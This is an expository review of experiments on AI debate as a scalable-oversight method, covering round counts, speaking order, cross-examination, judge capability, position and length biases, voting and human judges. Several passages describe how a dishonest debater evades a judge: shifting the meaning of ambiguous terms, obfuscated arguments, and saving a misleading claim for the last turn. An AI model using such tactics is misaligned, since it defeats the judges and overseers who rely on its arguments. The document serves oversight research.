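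In consultancy, more rounds made consultants less persuasive whichever answer they defended, but on balance raised the judge's accuracy. Khan and colleagues think the judge deferred less to the consultant as it read more questions and answers. Without an opponent, the consultant is challenged only by those questions, so shortening a consultancy lowers accuracy more than shortening a debate does.

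In their 2024 study, Kenton and colleagues cut both protocols from three rounds to one and found no significant effect. They also inferred from Khan and colleagues' result that if opening statements are enough to answer questions about stories, debaters gain little on those questions by pointing out each other's mistakes, which is a large part of debate's intended benefit.

In theory, rounds matter most when each one narrows the dispute, but neither study tested that kind of debate. In the prime-counting example, each round halves the disputed range, and the judge rules only on the number left at the end. In these experiments, the debaters kept arguing about the whole question and the judge read everything they wrote, so a third round gave them more room to argue without narrowing the dispute.

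Elasky and colleagues removed the rebuttals from proposer-critic debate, leaving the judge with the solution and the critic's opening statement. In the three pairings where debate had helped, 94 to 99% of the verdicts stayed the same, so the rebuttals could have changed accuracy by at most about six percentage points. The differences in macro-F1 were not statistically significant.

Rebuttals did not raise the scores in the two unsuccessful pairings either, but they may have changed how the judges worked. When their verdicts were correct, both judges had checked the arguments about twice as often after the full debate as after the critique alone. If the rebuttals caused this, they led weak judges to check more without making them better at checking.

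These tasks also suit a single critique unusually well, because the proposer can say little in reply once a critic has named an input on which the program fails. A dispute about whether an experiment supports a theory might need more exchanges before it reaches a claim the judge can check.

### The advantage of speaking last

In a sequential debate, the second debater reads the first debater's argument before replying in the same round. In the final round, the first debater cannot answer that reply. Simultaneous turns remove this advantage, although both debaters can still save a new claim for the final round.

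Simultaneous turns also make it easier to correct for a judge's preference for the speech shown first or second, because researchers can swap the two speeches in each round and ask for a second verdict. In a sequential debate, the swapped transcript would not make sense because the second speech answers the first.

Kenton and colleagues (2024) compared simultaneous and sequential debate and found no significant difference in the judge's accuracy. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) found that sequential debate significantly favoured the second speaker. They had four models debate 145 moral dilemmas and contentious questions of opinion, with Claude 3.5 Haiku as the judge. These questions had no agreed right answer, so the study could measure how often each debater won but not the judge's accuracy.

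Both results could be correct, because a bias towards the second speaker can almost disappear from average accuracy. The following figures are invented.

| | Honest debater wins | Second speaker wins |
|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous turns | 75% | No second speaker |
| Honest debater speaks first | 62% | 38% |
| Honest debater speaks second | 85% | 85% |
| Average of the two sequential cases | 73.5% | 61.5% |

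Moving to sequential turns lowers this judge's accuracy by only 1.5 points, a difference too small to detect in an experiment of ordinary size. Yet the second speaker wins more than 60% of the debates, so training models on these verdicts would partly reward them for speaking second.

The size of the bias in the 2025 study is uncertain because Carro and colleagues swapped the order of the speeches in simultaneous debates but could not do so in sequential ones. Some of the second speaker's advantage may come from the judge favoring whatever it read last, rather than from the extra chance to reply. Kenton and colleagues always placed the same debater's speech second in the transcript, even when both had written at once, so a preference for the later text would have affected their simultaneous and sequential debates equally.

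To avoid this bias, Carro and colleagues used simultaneous turns in their 2026 experiments with human and model judges. This has no drawback when both debaters start from assigned answers. In proposer-critic debate, however, the critic has to see the solution before criticising it. Elasky and colleagues let the critic read the solution, then had both models write their speeches simultaneously.

Kenton and colleagues used a stricter sequence in their 2026 training experiments, in which one model gave a solution, a second criticised it, and the first replied. The model defending the solution always spoke last, so a judge that favoured the last speaker would approve too many solutions.

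### Questions from the judge

Khan and colleagues also tested interactive debate, in which the judge can write a message after each round for both debaters to read. They expected this to help because the judge could steer the debate towards whatever was still unclear. Human judges were equally accurate with and without questions, but every model judge tested was less accurate with them.

GPT-4-Turbo wrote the questions in all of the model experiments, so the other judges' results do not show what they would have gained from asking their own. But GPT-4-Turbo also lost accuracy when it judged debates that included its own questions.

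Few researchers have repeated the test, so the evidence against judge questions comes mostly from one set of stories. Elasky and colleagues found no significant effect of judge questions on accuracy in preliminary experiments with Qwen3.5-122B and left them out of their main study. Kenton and colleagues left them out in 2024 because of Khan and colleagues' results.

Khan and colleagues' analysis of wrong verdicts may partly explain why questions helped so little. The debater with the correct answer failed to address the judge's concern in only 5% of the debates that human judges got wrong. Poor choice of quotations was a far more common cause. A judge who has not read the story can ask for better evidence, but the debater still has to find it. The opponent has read the story, so is better placed than the judge to know what is missing.

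The evidence conflicts on whether the judge's questions help in consultancy. Accuracy on the stories rose as the exchanges grew longer, and Khan and colleagues credit the questions for this. In Sudhir and colleagues' test on school mathematics, however, consultancy did far worse than a one-sided argument without questions.

### Evasions in debates between people

Cross-examination lets a debater question their opponent. It came out of experiments with human debaters and physics problems that Beth Barnes ran with Paul Christiano at OpenAI in 2019 and 2020. Their *Debate update* describes how the dishonest debater could avoid precise answers and steer the discussion away from weak points. In one debate, the dishonest debater pretended not to understand a question and replied with a new one.

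The researchers first gave the debates a fixed structure. Each debater stated a set of claims, the other could object to them, and the next round dealt with one disputed claim. Whoever won the final round won the debate. This structure made it harder to change the subject, but dishonest debaters could still exploit ambiguous words.

For example, a dishonest debater might claim that there are five primes up to 10, when there are four (2, 3, 5 and 7).

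1. The debater says that there are three primes between 0 and 5, and two between 5 and 10.
2. If the opponent disputes the first count, the debater lists 2, 3 and 5.
3. If the opponent disputes the second count instead, the debater lists 5 and 7.

Each count is right under some meaning of "between", but the total includes the number 5 twice. The structured format makes this trick more effective, because the next round covers only one of the two counts.

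Here the opponent could explain the problem in a sentence, but the physics debates were harder. In one, an iceberg with a large air bubble was floating in a tub of water, and the dishonest debater argued that the iceberg displaced more water once the air escaped, so the tub would overflow. The claim about displacement was true only if "the iceberg" meant the ice alone, but the overflow followed from it only if the term included the air. The debater could switch to whichever meaning suited the point under attack, and a judge new to the subject would struggle to notice.

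### Questioning an earlier copy

The remedy was to save a copy of a debater each time it made a statement. The opponent could later ask the copy what the statement meant and quote the answers to the judge. The copy did not know which part of the argument the opponent would attack, so it could not choose the most convenient meaning.

In the prime example, the opponent asks the copy whether the range from 5 to 10 includes 5. If the copy says no, the second count is wrong. If it says yes, the two ranges overlap and the counts no longer add up to the total. If different copies give different answers, the opponent can show the judge the contradiction. The questioning takes place outside the main debate, so the judge only has to read the answers that a debater quotes.

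A judge's question does not have this effect, because the debater who answers it has seen the whole debate so far and can fit the answer to the current dispute.

Because nobody can copy a person, Barnes and Christiano devised two substitutes. The first let a debater who was surprised by an opponent's answer go back to where the disputed term first appeared and make different moves from there. This depended on good faith, since a losing debater could keep sending the debate back. The second had questions answered by a teammate who had seen the debate only up to the original statement, which gave teams a reason to write down clearly in advance what they meant.

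### What evidence there is for cross-examination

Barnes and Christiano published no accuracy figure for cross-examination. They reported that it seemed to help in practical examples, but they were looking for ways to break the rules rather than comparing two fixed protocols. They wanted judges to be right more than 90% of the time.

The researchers also changed several things during the experiments, including the judges. After getting poor verdicts from online workers, they accepted only people who answered all five critical-reasoning questions correctly and got at least one easy physics question wrong. Even if they had recorded better verdicts over time, they could not have told how much of the improvement came from cross-examination and how much from stronger judges.

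Cross-examination does not help against obfuscated arguments. It exposes a debater who changes position, but a debater can defend an obfuscated argument consistently.

The theoretical case for cross-examination has a similar limit. If the debaters have unlimited ability, cross-examination extends what debate can settle from PSPACE to NEXP, a class believed to be larger. The debaters can rely on objects too large to describe to the judge, because each can question the other about any detail. If the debaters have only a realistic amount of computing time, Barnes and Christiano conclude that the judge can trust only conclusions in MA, a much smaller class. MA is roughly the set of problems that a judge could settle by checking one written argument of manageable length, using some random choices.

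Later papers have developed the idea of cross-examination, but no later experiment appears to have reported how it changes a judge's accuracy. Kenton and colleagues listed it as future work in 2024. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, describes a version in which a debater can erase the opponent's memory of the debate at any point and ask whether some statement is true or false. The answer then goes back into the main debate. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) analyses a mathematical model in which one system states the probability of each step of a computation, and a cross-examiner either accepts the figure or stops the debate to contest it.

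The original rule would be easy to test with language models. A researcher can cut the transcript at the disputed statement and ask the same model what it meant, without the substitutes that human debaters needed. The main difficulty would be random variation, because two copies of an honest model may also answer an obscure question differently. The judge would have to tell these harmless differences from a real change of position, and a weak judge might fail. Running the same debates with and without cross-examination, before both a weak and a strong judge, would show which judge gains more from it.

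### Whether training would make these features matter

Almost all of these results come from prompted, untrained debaters. Kenton and colleagues noted in 2024 that extra rounds might help more once models learn to attack what their opponent said in the previous round. Elasky and colleagues limit their conclusion to verdicts in debates between untrained models, because a rebuttal that changes no verdicts could still produce useful training data.

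Some of Khan and colleagues' results support this reply. In 26% of the debates that human judges got wrong, the debater with the correct answer did not respond adequately to the opponent's arguments. These debaters had a chance to rebut but used it poorly, so we can learn little from their debates about what a skilled rebuttal would add.

Extra turns did not clearly help human debaters either, even though people already know how to answer an argument. Kenton and colleagues recount that in the 2022 experiments on long texts, neither one-turn nor two-turn debates written by people significantly improved human judges' accuracy.

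The most direct evidence from trained debaters comes from Kenton and colleagues' 2026 study, in which a rebuttal made a weakened judge more reliable but did not help the ordinary judge. In Khan and colleagues' earlier experiment, extra rounds lowered the weaker judge's accuracy. Training may explain the difference, but the tasks also differed. Kenton and colleagues used mathematics problems that the judge could see, and the rebuttal answered a specific criticism of a solution. Training debaters under one-round and three-round rules on the same questions would show whether training is the cause.

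Training could also make badly chosen rules more harmful. A model rewarded for winning may learn to exploit the small advantage of speaking last by holding back its most misleading claim until nobody can answer it. Under cross-examination, a debater does best if its opponent cannot predict its answers but its own copies all give the same one. The researchers who proposed the rule suspected that this game has no stable solution, so models trained on it might keep changing their strategies without settling on honest ones.

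## Strengthening the judge while the protocol stays the same

Researchers can also keep the rules of an exchange fixed and change only the judge. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tested 13 language models as judges of debates, from the small Llama 3.2 3B to a version of ChatGPT-4o.

### How judging improves with general capability

Every model also served as a debater, and each judge read debates by every model. The debaters took turns over three rounds, and the judge then chose between their answers. The questions came from four of the datasets that Kenton and colleagues had used, 20 each from TruthfulQA, BoolQ, QuALITY and PrOntoQA. The judge could not read any article that came with a question.

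Engels and colleagues gave each model two Elo ratings, one as a judge and one as a debater. The judge rating was based on how often the model's verdicts were right. They compared both ratings with the model's rating on Chatbot Arena, a public site where people vote for the better of two models' replies. A judge that was right in 60% of debates would be right in about 73% if its judge rating rose by 100 points.

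On TruthfulQA, models with higher general ratings were better judges, while the strength of the debaters made little difference. The pattern was similar on QuALITY and, with more noise, on PrOntoQA. On BoolQ, neither stronger judges nor stronger debaters changed the results much.

The finding about debaters conflicts with that of Khan and colleagues, whose more persuasive debaters led to more accurate verdicts on QuALITY. Khan and colleagues' result is more reliable because they used 400 questions. The other study used only 20, which gives a 95% margin of error of about 19 points on an accuracy of 75%.

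Engels and colleagues expected judging ability to stay flat below some minimum capability, then rise, then level off once a model could do no better. They saw all three stages in a simple game in which players take turns counting up by one to four numbers and whoever says 21 wins. The weakest models often broke the rules, and the strongest played perfectly. They don't name a levelling-off point for judges of debates, and their strongest judge was far weaker than current models, so the experiment cannot show whether today's judges have reached one.

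The experiment had no unaided judges for comparison. Judges see all of the material in TruthfulQA and PrOntoQA, so a more capable judge would probably have done better on them even without debate. The results therefore show how much a stronger judge improved accuracy under debate, but not how much the debate contributed.

A stronger judge made little difference in another of their games, in which a model hides a flaw in a program and the judge has to say whether there is one. However, the judge also won whenever the model failed to produce a working flaw, which makes the difference between judges look smaller than it was.

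### Replacing a judge with the next model

The 13 models covered a wide range of ability, but a laboratory is more likely to upgrade its judge to the next size up or the latest release, which may not help. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) compared four sizes of Qwen3 and four successive releases of MiniMax M2, with two other strong models for reference. The judge chose the better of two replies on three datasets and graded single answers on a three-level scale on the fourth, Judge's Verdict.

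| Dataset | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-32B | Best judge tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLMBar (adversarial comparisons) | 46.3% | 67.8% | 90.0% (GLM-5.1) |
| PandaLM | 77.9% | 76.9% | 85.7% (MiniMax-M2.7) |
| Chatbot Arena sample | 62.5% | 68.8% | 74.2% (mimo-v2-pro) |
| Judge's Verdict | 59.5% | 53.0% | 68.0% (GLM-5.1) |

A judge nearly 19 times larger did much better on LLMBar and somewhat better on the Chatbot Arena sample. On the other two datasets it scored slightly lower, by amounts that chance could explain.

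Yang and colleagues made 18 comparisons between neighbouring models in the two product lines. After they corrected for the number of tests, only the step from Qwen3-1.7B to Qwen3-4B was significant, and only on LLMBar and Chatbot Arena. No MiniMax release was significantly better than the one before it. These judges read no debates, but the same problem could affect experiments that compare protocol gains across judges. If two neighbouring models judge a task equally well, comparing them would reveal little about how protocol gains change with judge strength.

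### Biases in position, length and confidence

Yang and colleagues also swapped the two replies on LLMBar and added harmless padding to measure how much a reply's position and length swayed their judges.

| Bias measure | Qwen3-1.7B | MiniMax releases |
|---|---|---|
| Share of verdicts that changed when the replies swapped places | 32.0% | 11.7% to 14.7% |
| Length bias score | 0.547 | about 0.13 |

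Both biases were smaller in stronger judges, but neither disappeared. Researchers can stop a position bias from favouring one side by showing each pair in both orders, but this does not make the judge better at telling which side is right. When a verdict changes with the order, one of the two verdicts is wrong, so a judge that reverses itself on 14.7% of pairs cannot average more than about 93% accuracy across both orders.

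Kenton and colleagues found that position bias was often greater in debate than under other protocols. Showing the answers in both orders did not significantly change average accuracy, so they concluded that randomizing the order was enough.

Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, tested 13 models as judges on 650 questions with six answers each. Every judge compared all 15 pairs of answers to each question in both orders. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave inconsistent verdicts on 7.2% of pairs when the answers came from six models of very different ability, and on 25.0% when they all came from one model and so were closer in quality. The second case is closer to training, where a judge often has to compare several attempts by the same model.

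More capable models were not always more consistent. GPT-5-Chat was inconsistent on 43.6% of the harder pairs, compared with 38.8% for the much smaller Qwen3-4B. A consistent judge can still be wrong if it makes the same mistake in both orders, but the less consistent models in this test also tended to make more errors on two benchmarks with known answers.

A third bias is overconfidence. Khan and colleagues calculated GPT-4-Turbo's confidence from the probabilities it assigned to the answer letters A and B, and found that it was overconfident under every protocol. In a quarter of the cases where swapping the answers reversed its verdict, it was more than 98% confident both times. Overconfidence makes it harder for developers to keep the confident verdicts and send the rest to a person. In consultancy, even GPT-4-Turbo's most confident verdicts were not especially accurate. Khan and colleagues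 measured confidence for only one model judge, so they could not test whether overconfidence shrinks as judges improve.

### Worked examples and written reasoning

Adding examples to the prompt can also make the same judge more accurate. Khan and colleagues began the judge's prompt with examples of finished debates, each followed by the correct answer. They took the debates from Michael and colleagues' experiments with human debaters. Up to four examples raised GPT-4-Turbo's accuracy by about 6 points, but the weaker judge, GPT-3.5-Turbo, gained nothing and became less accurate as the number of examples grew.

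Debates that human judges had got wrong worked no better as examples than randomly chosen ones, although the researchers had expected them to be more instructive. Using more than four of these debates lowered GPT-4-Turbo's accuracy.

Kenton and colleagues found that giving the judge six examples did not significantly improve overall accuracy across their nine tasks. Khan and colleagues' examples may have helped more because they all concerned the same kind of story as the test questions.

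Kenton and colleagues also asked judges to reason in writing before giving a verdict. This either lowered accuracy or made no significant difference. The researchers suspected that weak judges relied on their own reasoning and disregarded the debaters' better reasoning.

That result may not apply to newer models, which developers train to reason at length before answering. Feng and colleagues found that gpt-oss-120B gave slightly more consistent verdicts at its higher reasoning settings, but their test had no debaters whose arguments the judge could disregard.

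### Criteria and long lists of rules

Feng and colleagues had more success with fixed criteria. They suspected that judges were inconsistent partly because their standards changed from one pair of answers to the next, so they had the judge write its criteria once for each question and use them for every pair. This reduced inconsistent verdicts by 16.1%.

A long list of criteria can have the opposite effect. In *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, Liao, Nadeem and colleagues asked judges whether a reply broke any of the rules in the Model Spec, OpenAI's published guidelines for its models. In one case, a parent asked whether melatonin was safe for a 10-year-old. The reply called it generally safe, suggested trying it for a few weeks and did not recommend seeing a doctor. Claude Haiku 5.5 judged that the reply broke the rule against giving regulated advice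 when it checked that rule alone, but found no violation when it checked all 57 rules at once.

In almost all such contradictions, the judge was more lenient when it had more rules to check. Every model tested became less consistent as the list of rules grew. Clearer rules and further training of the judge helped, but prompts that asked for structured reasoning did not reliably help.

### Training the judge

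Khan and colleagues trained GPT-3.5-Turbo on 569 debates between people, again from the experiments by Michael and colleagues. They removed the human judge's last question from each transcript because it often revealed which answer the judge preferred. When the training data paired each transcript with only the correct answer, GPT-3.5-Turbo became as accurate as Claude 2.1, a stronger model with no such training. When the data also included the human judge's reasoning, accuracy fell. The researchers suggested that imitating human reasoning kept the model from learning to weigh arguments in a way that suited it better.

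Training the judge was therefore a substitute for using a more capable model, at least on these stories. The later experiment with trained judges on MMLU-Pro extended this result to problems the judge could see, where GPT-3.5 benefited from debates only after training on them.

Specialised judge models are now common. Feng and colleagues used the harder pairs of answers to compare six of these judges with the general models they were built from.

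| General model | Trained judge | Inconsistent verdicts, before → after training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | M-Prometheus-3B | 68.7% → 49.0% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | JudgeLRM-3B | 68.7% → 75.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | M-Prometheus-7B | 81.5% → 52.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | JudgeLRM-7B | 81.5% → 64.3% |
| Mistral-7B | Prometheus-7B-V2.0 | 76.5% → 59.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Skywork-Critic-8B | 57.3% → 44.0% |

Training made five of the six small models more consistent judges. Feng and colleagues blame the exception, JudgeLRM-3B, on flawed human preferences in its training data, which they think a small model is more likely to absorb. The best of the trained judges in the table was still far less consistent than Gemini 2.5 Pro, a much larger model with no special training as a judge.

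### Several verdicts instead of one

Taking the majority of three votes raised GPT-4-Turbo's accuracy in judging debates by 4 points, eliminating about 19% of its errors. More votes did not help. In consultancy, voting lowered accuracy by up to half a point. One likely reason is that the judge tended to believe the consultant whichever answer it defended. Voting makes such a judge follow the consultant more consistently, which helps when the consultant is right and does equal harm when it is wrong.

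Voting works well only if the judges make different mistakes. Yang and colleagues measured this with an error correlation, ρ, which is 0 if the votes are independent and 1 if the judges are always right or wrong together. They treated each question as having its own probability q that a vote is correct. These probabilities follow a beta distribution whose mean is the single judge's accuracy, p:

q ~ Beta(ps, (1 − p)s), where s = 1/ρ − 1

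If each vote has probability q of being right on a given question, the accuracy of a majority of three votes is the average of 3q² − 2q³ over all questions. For a judge that is right 70% of the time, three independent votes would raise accuracy to 78.4%, but votes with a correlation of ρ = 0.7 would raise it only to 70.4%.

The measured correlations on LLMBar were about that high or higher. Repeated votes by one MiniMax model had a correlation between 0.66 and 0.71, and votes by one Qwen3 model between 0.94 and 0.97. Using five votes instead of one raised Qwen3-1.7B's accuracy from 46.3% to 48.2%. Panels of models from different companies also did worse than independent votes would have, so their errors were not independent either.

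Feng and colleagues found modest gains from mixed panels. A panel of three weaker models was inconsistent on 11.6% of the easier pairs and 40.0% of the harder ones, compared with 13.3% and 41.5% for its best member alone. A panel of three stronger models improved even less on its best member, with inconsistency on the harder pairs falling from 25.0% to 24.5%.

Human judges in Khan and colleagues' study gained more from pooling. Combining several people's verdicts, weighted by their confidence, raised accuracy in debate from 88% to 95–98%. The researchers could not tell whether pooling mainly corrected the judges' mistakes or the honest debaters'.

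### Judges who discuss the case with one another

Members of a panel can also argue before they vote. Studies of model judges often call this debate, although the speakers are judges comparing verdicts rather than debaters defending opposing answers.

Yang and colleagues paired judges on LLMBar for up to three rounds of rebuttal, and accuracy rose sharply for the weak judges. Between the first round and the final result, it rose by 31.7 percentage points when Qwen3-1.7B was paired with GLM-5.1 and by 30.5 points when it was paired with MiniMax-M2.7. Pairing Qwen3-4B with GLM-5.1 raised accuracy by 24.3 points, to 89.7%. Pairs from the same family and pairs of two strong judges gained between 0.5 and 5 points.

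Yang and colleagues warn against crediting these gains to the discussion. If their software could not read a judge's first verdict, it recorded the first answer as the judge's choice. If it could not read a later verdict, it kept the previous one. A weak judge whose first reply was unreadable could therefore appear to have changed its verdict once it wrote a readable one. The software saved the verdicts but not the judges' full replies, so nobody can check how often this happened without running the experiment again.

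Even if the gains are real, they may not be worth the cost. Working alone, GLM-5.1 scored 90.0% on LLMBar, slightly more than it did together with Qwen3-4B. A laboratory that could afford GLM-5.1 as a discussion partner could have used it as the only judge.

Feng and colleagues got mostly negative results from ChatEval, a system in which copies of one model discuss a case in different roles, such as critic and scientist. Qwen3-4B's share of inconsistent verdicts rose from 12.9% to 33.4% on the easier pairs and from 38.6% to 65.1% on the harder ones. Qwen3-30B also became less consistent on the easier pairs, but its share of inconsistent verdicts on the harder ones fell from 64.9% to 51.8%. Changing the roles, the speaking order or the number of rounds did not make the discussions better than a single judge.

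### Where the judge ends and the protocol begins

Some of these improvements could also count as changes to the protocol. A workable rule is to attribute an improvement to the judge if the exchange it reads stays the same. By this rule, voting, worked examples, a better judge prompt and training all strengthen the judge. A discussion among judges is harder to classify, because each judge reads arguments that were not in the original exchange. If pooling human verdicts helped because it combined different debates on the same question, the gain would be partly due to the protocol.

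Liao and colleagues' results show how the same problem can be addressed by improving either the judge or the protocol. A laboratory can train the judge to apply 57 rules consistently, or change the protocol so that the judge checks one rule at a time. If either remedy removes most of the errors, adding the other will achieve little.

Other judge improvements work only with a particular protocol. Khan and colleagues' instructions about verified quotations would be useless to a judge who saw no quotations. Training on debates prepares a judge for debates, so comparing a judge trained this way with an untrained one is likely to make debate and judge strength look like complements. The MMLU-Pro experiment reduced this problem by training its baseline judge too.

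Whether researchers count a prompt as part of the judge or part of the protocol can change how they interpret a result. In the programming experiments by Elasky and colleagues, a simpler prompt for the smaller judge removed almost half of debate's lead over consultancy. If the prompt is part of the judge, then a better judge partly replaced the critic, but if it is part of the protocol, the original comparison used a badly designed form of consultancy.

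## Experiments with human judges

Human judges take weeks to recruit, train and select, while researchers can replace a model judge with a stronger one in minutes. Few experiments have compared human judges of different ability. Most have kept the same judges and changed the protocol, and the earliest of these found no benefit from debate.

### Arguments that did not help

In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) tested the simplest form of debate, with one argument for each answer and no replies. They paid 14 experienced writers to argue for right and wrong answers to questions from a draft of QuALITY. Each argument was limited to 500 characters and came with one to three extracts from the text.

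The judges were 194 workers from Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. They had 90 seconds with the full text, enough to search a story of about 5,000 words but not to read it. Some saw only the text, some also saw the extracts, and some saw the arguments as well as the extracts and text.

The researchers chose each wrong answer because it had fooled readers in a hurry, because careful readers had rated it the most plausible wrong answer, or both. They reported accuracy separately for these groups of questions.

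| What the judge saw | Both reasons | Fooled hurried readers only | Plausible to careful readers only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 68.0% | 70.2% | 62.5% |
| Text and extracts | 73.3% | 74.0% | 72.3% |
| Text, extracts and arguments | 71.7% | 71.2% | 67.7% |

The extracts raised accuracy by about 4 to 10 points, but adding the arguments lowered it by about 2 to 5. Among 91 workers surveyed, those who said they had read the extracts were more accurate with them, but reading the arguments made no difference. Nearly a quarter said they distrusted the arguments and ignored them. Parrish and colleagues suspected that debate needed rebuttals, since neither writer had responded to the other.

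Most of the same team added rebuttals six months later in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*. They tested 32 freelancers, kept the 16 who did best, and gave them up to five minutes per judgement. Judges could also abstain, which under the first payment scheme had a higher expected payoff than answering only if they were less than 60% sure. Judges answered correctly 74.8% of the time with extracts alone, 72.8% with opening arguments, and 72.2% with rebuttals as well.

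Leaving out abstentions, about 81% of the judges' answers were right without arguments and 78% with them. When the researchers changed the payments to encourage judges to abstain when they were less than 75% confident, 82 to 83% of answers were right, with or without arguments.

Poor writing probably doesn't explain these results. The researchers rated a sample of the arguments and rebuttals above 7 out of 10 on average, and 85 to 90% of the rebuttals clearly addressed the opposing argument.

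### Skilled debaters and a hidden story

Michael and colleagues obtained a different result in 2023. Their 19 participants, who both debated and judged, included 12 undergraduates from New York University's debate team. The judge never saw the story, could question the debaters after each round, and decided when to stop. The researchers ranked judges by their average score on this formula:

Score = log₂(probability given to the correct answer) − 0.05 × number of extra rounds

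The participants completed 413 debates and consultancies, some with people arguing and some with GPT-4, and people judged all of them. For a well-calibrated judge who was 90% sure, another round was worthwhile if it raised that confidence to 92%.

| Who argued | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|
| People | 74% (96 sessions) | 84% (154 sessions) |
| GPT-4 | 80% (76 sessions) | 78% (87 sessions) |

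When people argued, judges were 10 percentage points more accurate with debate than with consultancy, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.04). When GPT-4 argued, the difference was not significant. GPT-4 debated poorly, and 35% of the text it quoted had already appeared in the debate, compared with 3% for people. It was also less convincing when defending wrong answers. Judges were right 87% of the time when a GPT-4 consultant defended the wrong answer, but only 60% of the time when a human consultant did.

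The comparison was not fully controlled. The researchers began collecting debates in February 2023 but did not introduce consultancy until June, and the group of participants changed in between. After they adjusted for differences between judges, debate's lead was still statistically significant, but barely (p = 0.049).

### Why the result changed

Michael and colleagues point to several differences from the 2022 experiments. Their debates had no fixed length, so a debater always had to expect another rebuttal. Judges could ask questions, and they had to rely on the debaters for information about the story, which the earlier judges could search themselves.

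The experiments also used different baselines. The 2022 experiments compared arguments and extracts with extracts alone, while the 2023 experiment compared debate with a single unreliable adviser. The results are easier to compare when both are measured against a judge with no help. In 91% of the 2023 debates, the judge began with between 45% and 55% confidence in either answer, so unaided accuracy would have been close to 50% and debate raised it by roughly 34 points. In the one-turn experiment, judges with only the text were already right 62 to 70% of the time, and extracts and arguments together added between 1 and 5 points.

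The 2023 experiment did not test quotations alone, so it does not contradict the earlier finding that written arguments add nothing to good extracts. But its result was not simply due to judges seeing more of the story. Judges were more accurate after debates than after consultancies, even though human debaters revealed 3.5% of the story on average and human consultants revealed 5.8%. Debates were also shorter, averaging 2.7 rounds compared with 4.0 for consultancies.

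### Choosing 21 judges from 30 recruits

Khan and colleagues used the same GPT-4-Turbo debaters and consultants in their human trial as in their tests with model judges. They hired 30 fluent English speakers as judges at $35 an hour and spent two weeks training and testing them.

In the first week, the recruits answered 24 easier questions and saw the correct answer after each one. In the second, they judged 24 hard questions without feedback. The researchers then removed the quarter of recruits who agreed least with the others, along with everyone whose written explanations the researchers had rated as poor. The remaining 21 also practiced matching their confidence to their accuracy for one to two hours.

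The researchers chose not to select recruits by accuracy, because developers who need scalable oversight may have no answer key for the hard questions. They later found that ranking the recruits by agreement gave much the same order as ranking them by accuracy. A laboratory may therefore be able to choose better judges without knowing the right answers, at least if most recruits do not make the same mistakes.

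In the main trial, the judges gave 953 verdicts on 47 questions. They were right 88% of the time with debate and 78% with consultancy. In a separate test with 24 other questions, they were right 60% of the time without help. Three quarters of the judges who answered a survey found debates easier to judge than consultancies, and 81% relied mostly on the quotations.

The judges' confidence also helped identify correct verdicts. In debates without judge questions, they gave 65% of their verdicts with at least 75% confidence, and 94% of those verdicts were correct.

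### People and models under the same protocols

The trial also allows a comparison between two kinds of judge. The figures for GPT-4-Turbo are those from its main test as a judge.

| What the judge received | GPT-4-Turbo | People | Gain from using people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question and answers only | 48% | 60% | 12 points |
| Consultancy | 54% | 78% | 24 points |
| Debate | 76% | 88% | 12 points |

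People were the stronger judges in every row. Whether they gained more from debate than GPT-4-Turbo did depends on the baseline.

| Change of protocol | Scale | GPT-4-Turbo | People | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided to debate | Percentage points | 28 | 28 | Neither |
| Unaided to debate | Share of errors removed | 54% | 70% | Complements |
| Unaided to debate | Log-odds | 1.23 | 1.59 | Complements |
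| Consultancy to debate | Percentage points | 22 | 10 | Substitutes |
| Consultancy to debate | Share of errors removed | 48% | 45% | Substitutes |
| Consultancy to debate | Log-odds | 0.99 | 0.73 | Substitutes |

The two baselines give different results because consultancy helped people much more than it helped GPT-4-Turbo. Compared with judging unaided, it raised people's accuracy by 18 points and the model's by only 6. In *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael says the model judge chose the consultant's answer about 90% of the time, which kept its accuracy close to 50%. People were better at rejecting a consultant's wrong answer, so an opposing debater had fewer mistakes to correct.

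The GPT-4-Turbo figures and the human figures for debate and consultancy come from the same 47 questions, but the human unaided figure comes from the other 24. The tie at 28 points therefore depends on the two sets being equally easy to guess. If people had scored 50% unaided on the 47 questions, their gain from debate would have been 38 points, and the two improvements would have been complements on every scale.

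The comparison with consultancy doesn't have this problem, but it is still imprecise. With 47 questions, the margin of error on GPT-4-Turbo's debate score alone is about 12 points either way, as large as the difference between the gains of 22 and 10 points. The trial is therefore too small to show that people gain less than models from replacing consultancy with debate.

People also differ from models in what persuades them, so replacing a model judge with a person changes more than the judge's strength. Khan and colleagues tested two weaker debaters, versions of Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5-Turbo, with human judges on another 32 questions. Model judges had rated the Claude debater 139 Elo points above the GPT debater, but people were about equally accurate with both. Carro and colleagues later found that people corrected their judgements through debate while weaker models did not.

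### Claims on which judges already had opinions

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) used 121 claims about COVID-19, a subject on which people are more likely to have strong opinions than a character in an unfamiliar story. One claim was that homemade cloth masks block airborne bacteria and viruses less effectively than surgical masks. The researchers screened 650 people and chose 34 with mainstream beliefs about the disease and 34 sceptics.

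Each judge gave an initial verdict, read three rounds of debate or consultancy with the chance to ask questions, and then gave a final verdict. GPT-4o wrote all the arguments and could cite reference sources. Each protocol had 448 sessions.

| Judges | Debate, before → after | Consultancy, before → after | Debate's lead after the exchange |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% | 15.2 points |
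| Sceptical | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% | 4.7 points |
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% | 10.1 points |

Debate raised accuracy by about 7 points over judges' initial verdicts, both for judges with mainstream beliefs and for sceptics. The groups differed in consultancy, which lowered mainstream judges' accuracy by 7.5 points and raised sceptics' by 5. The researchers nevertheless describe debate's benefit as greatest for mainstream judges.

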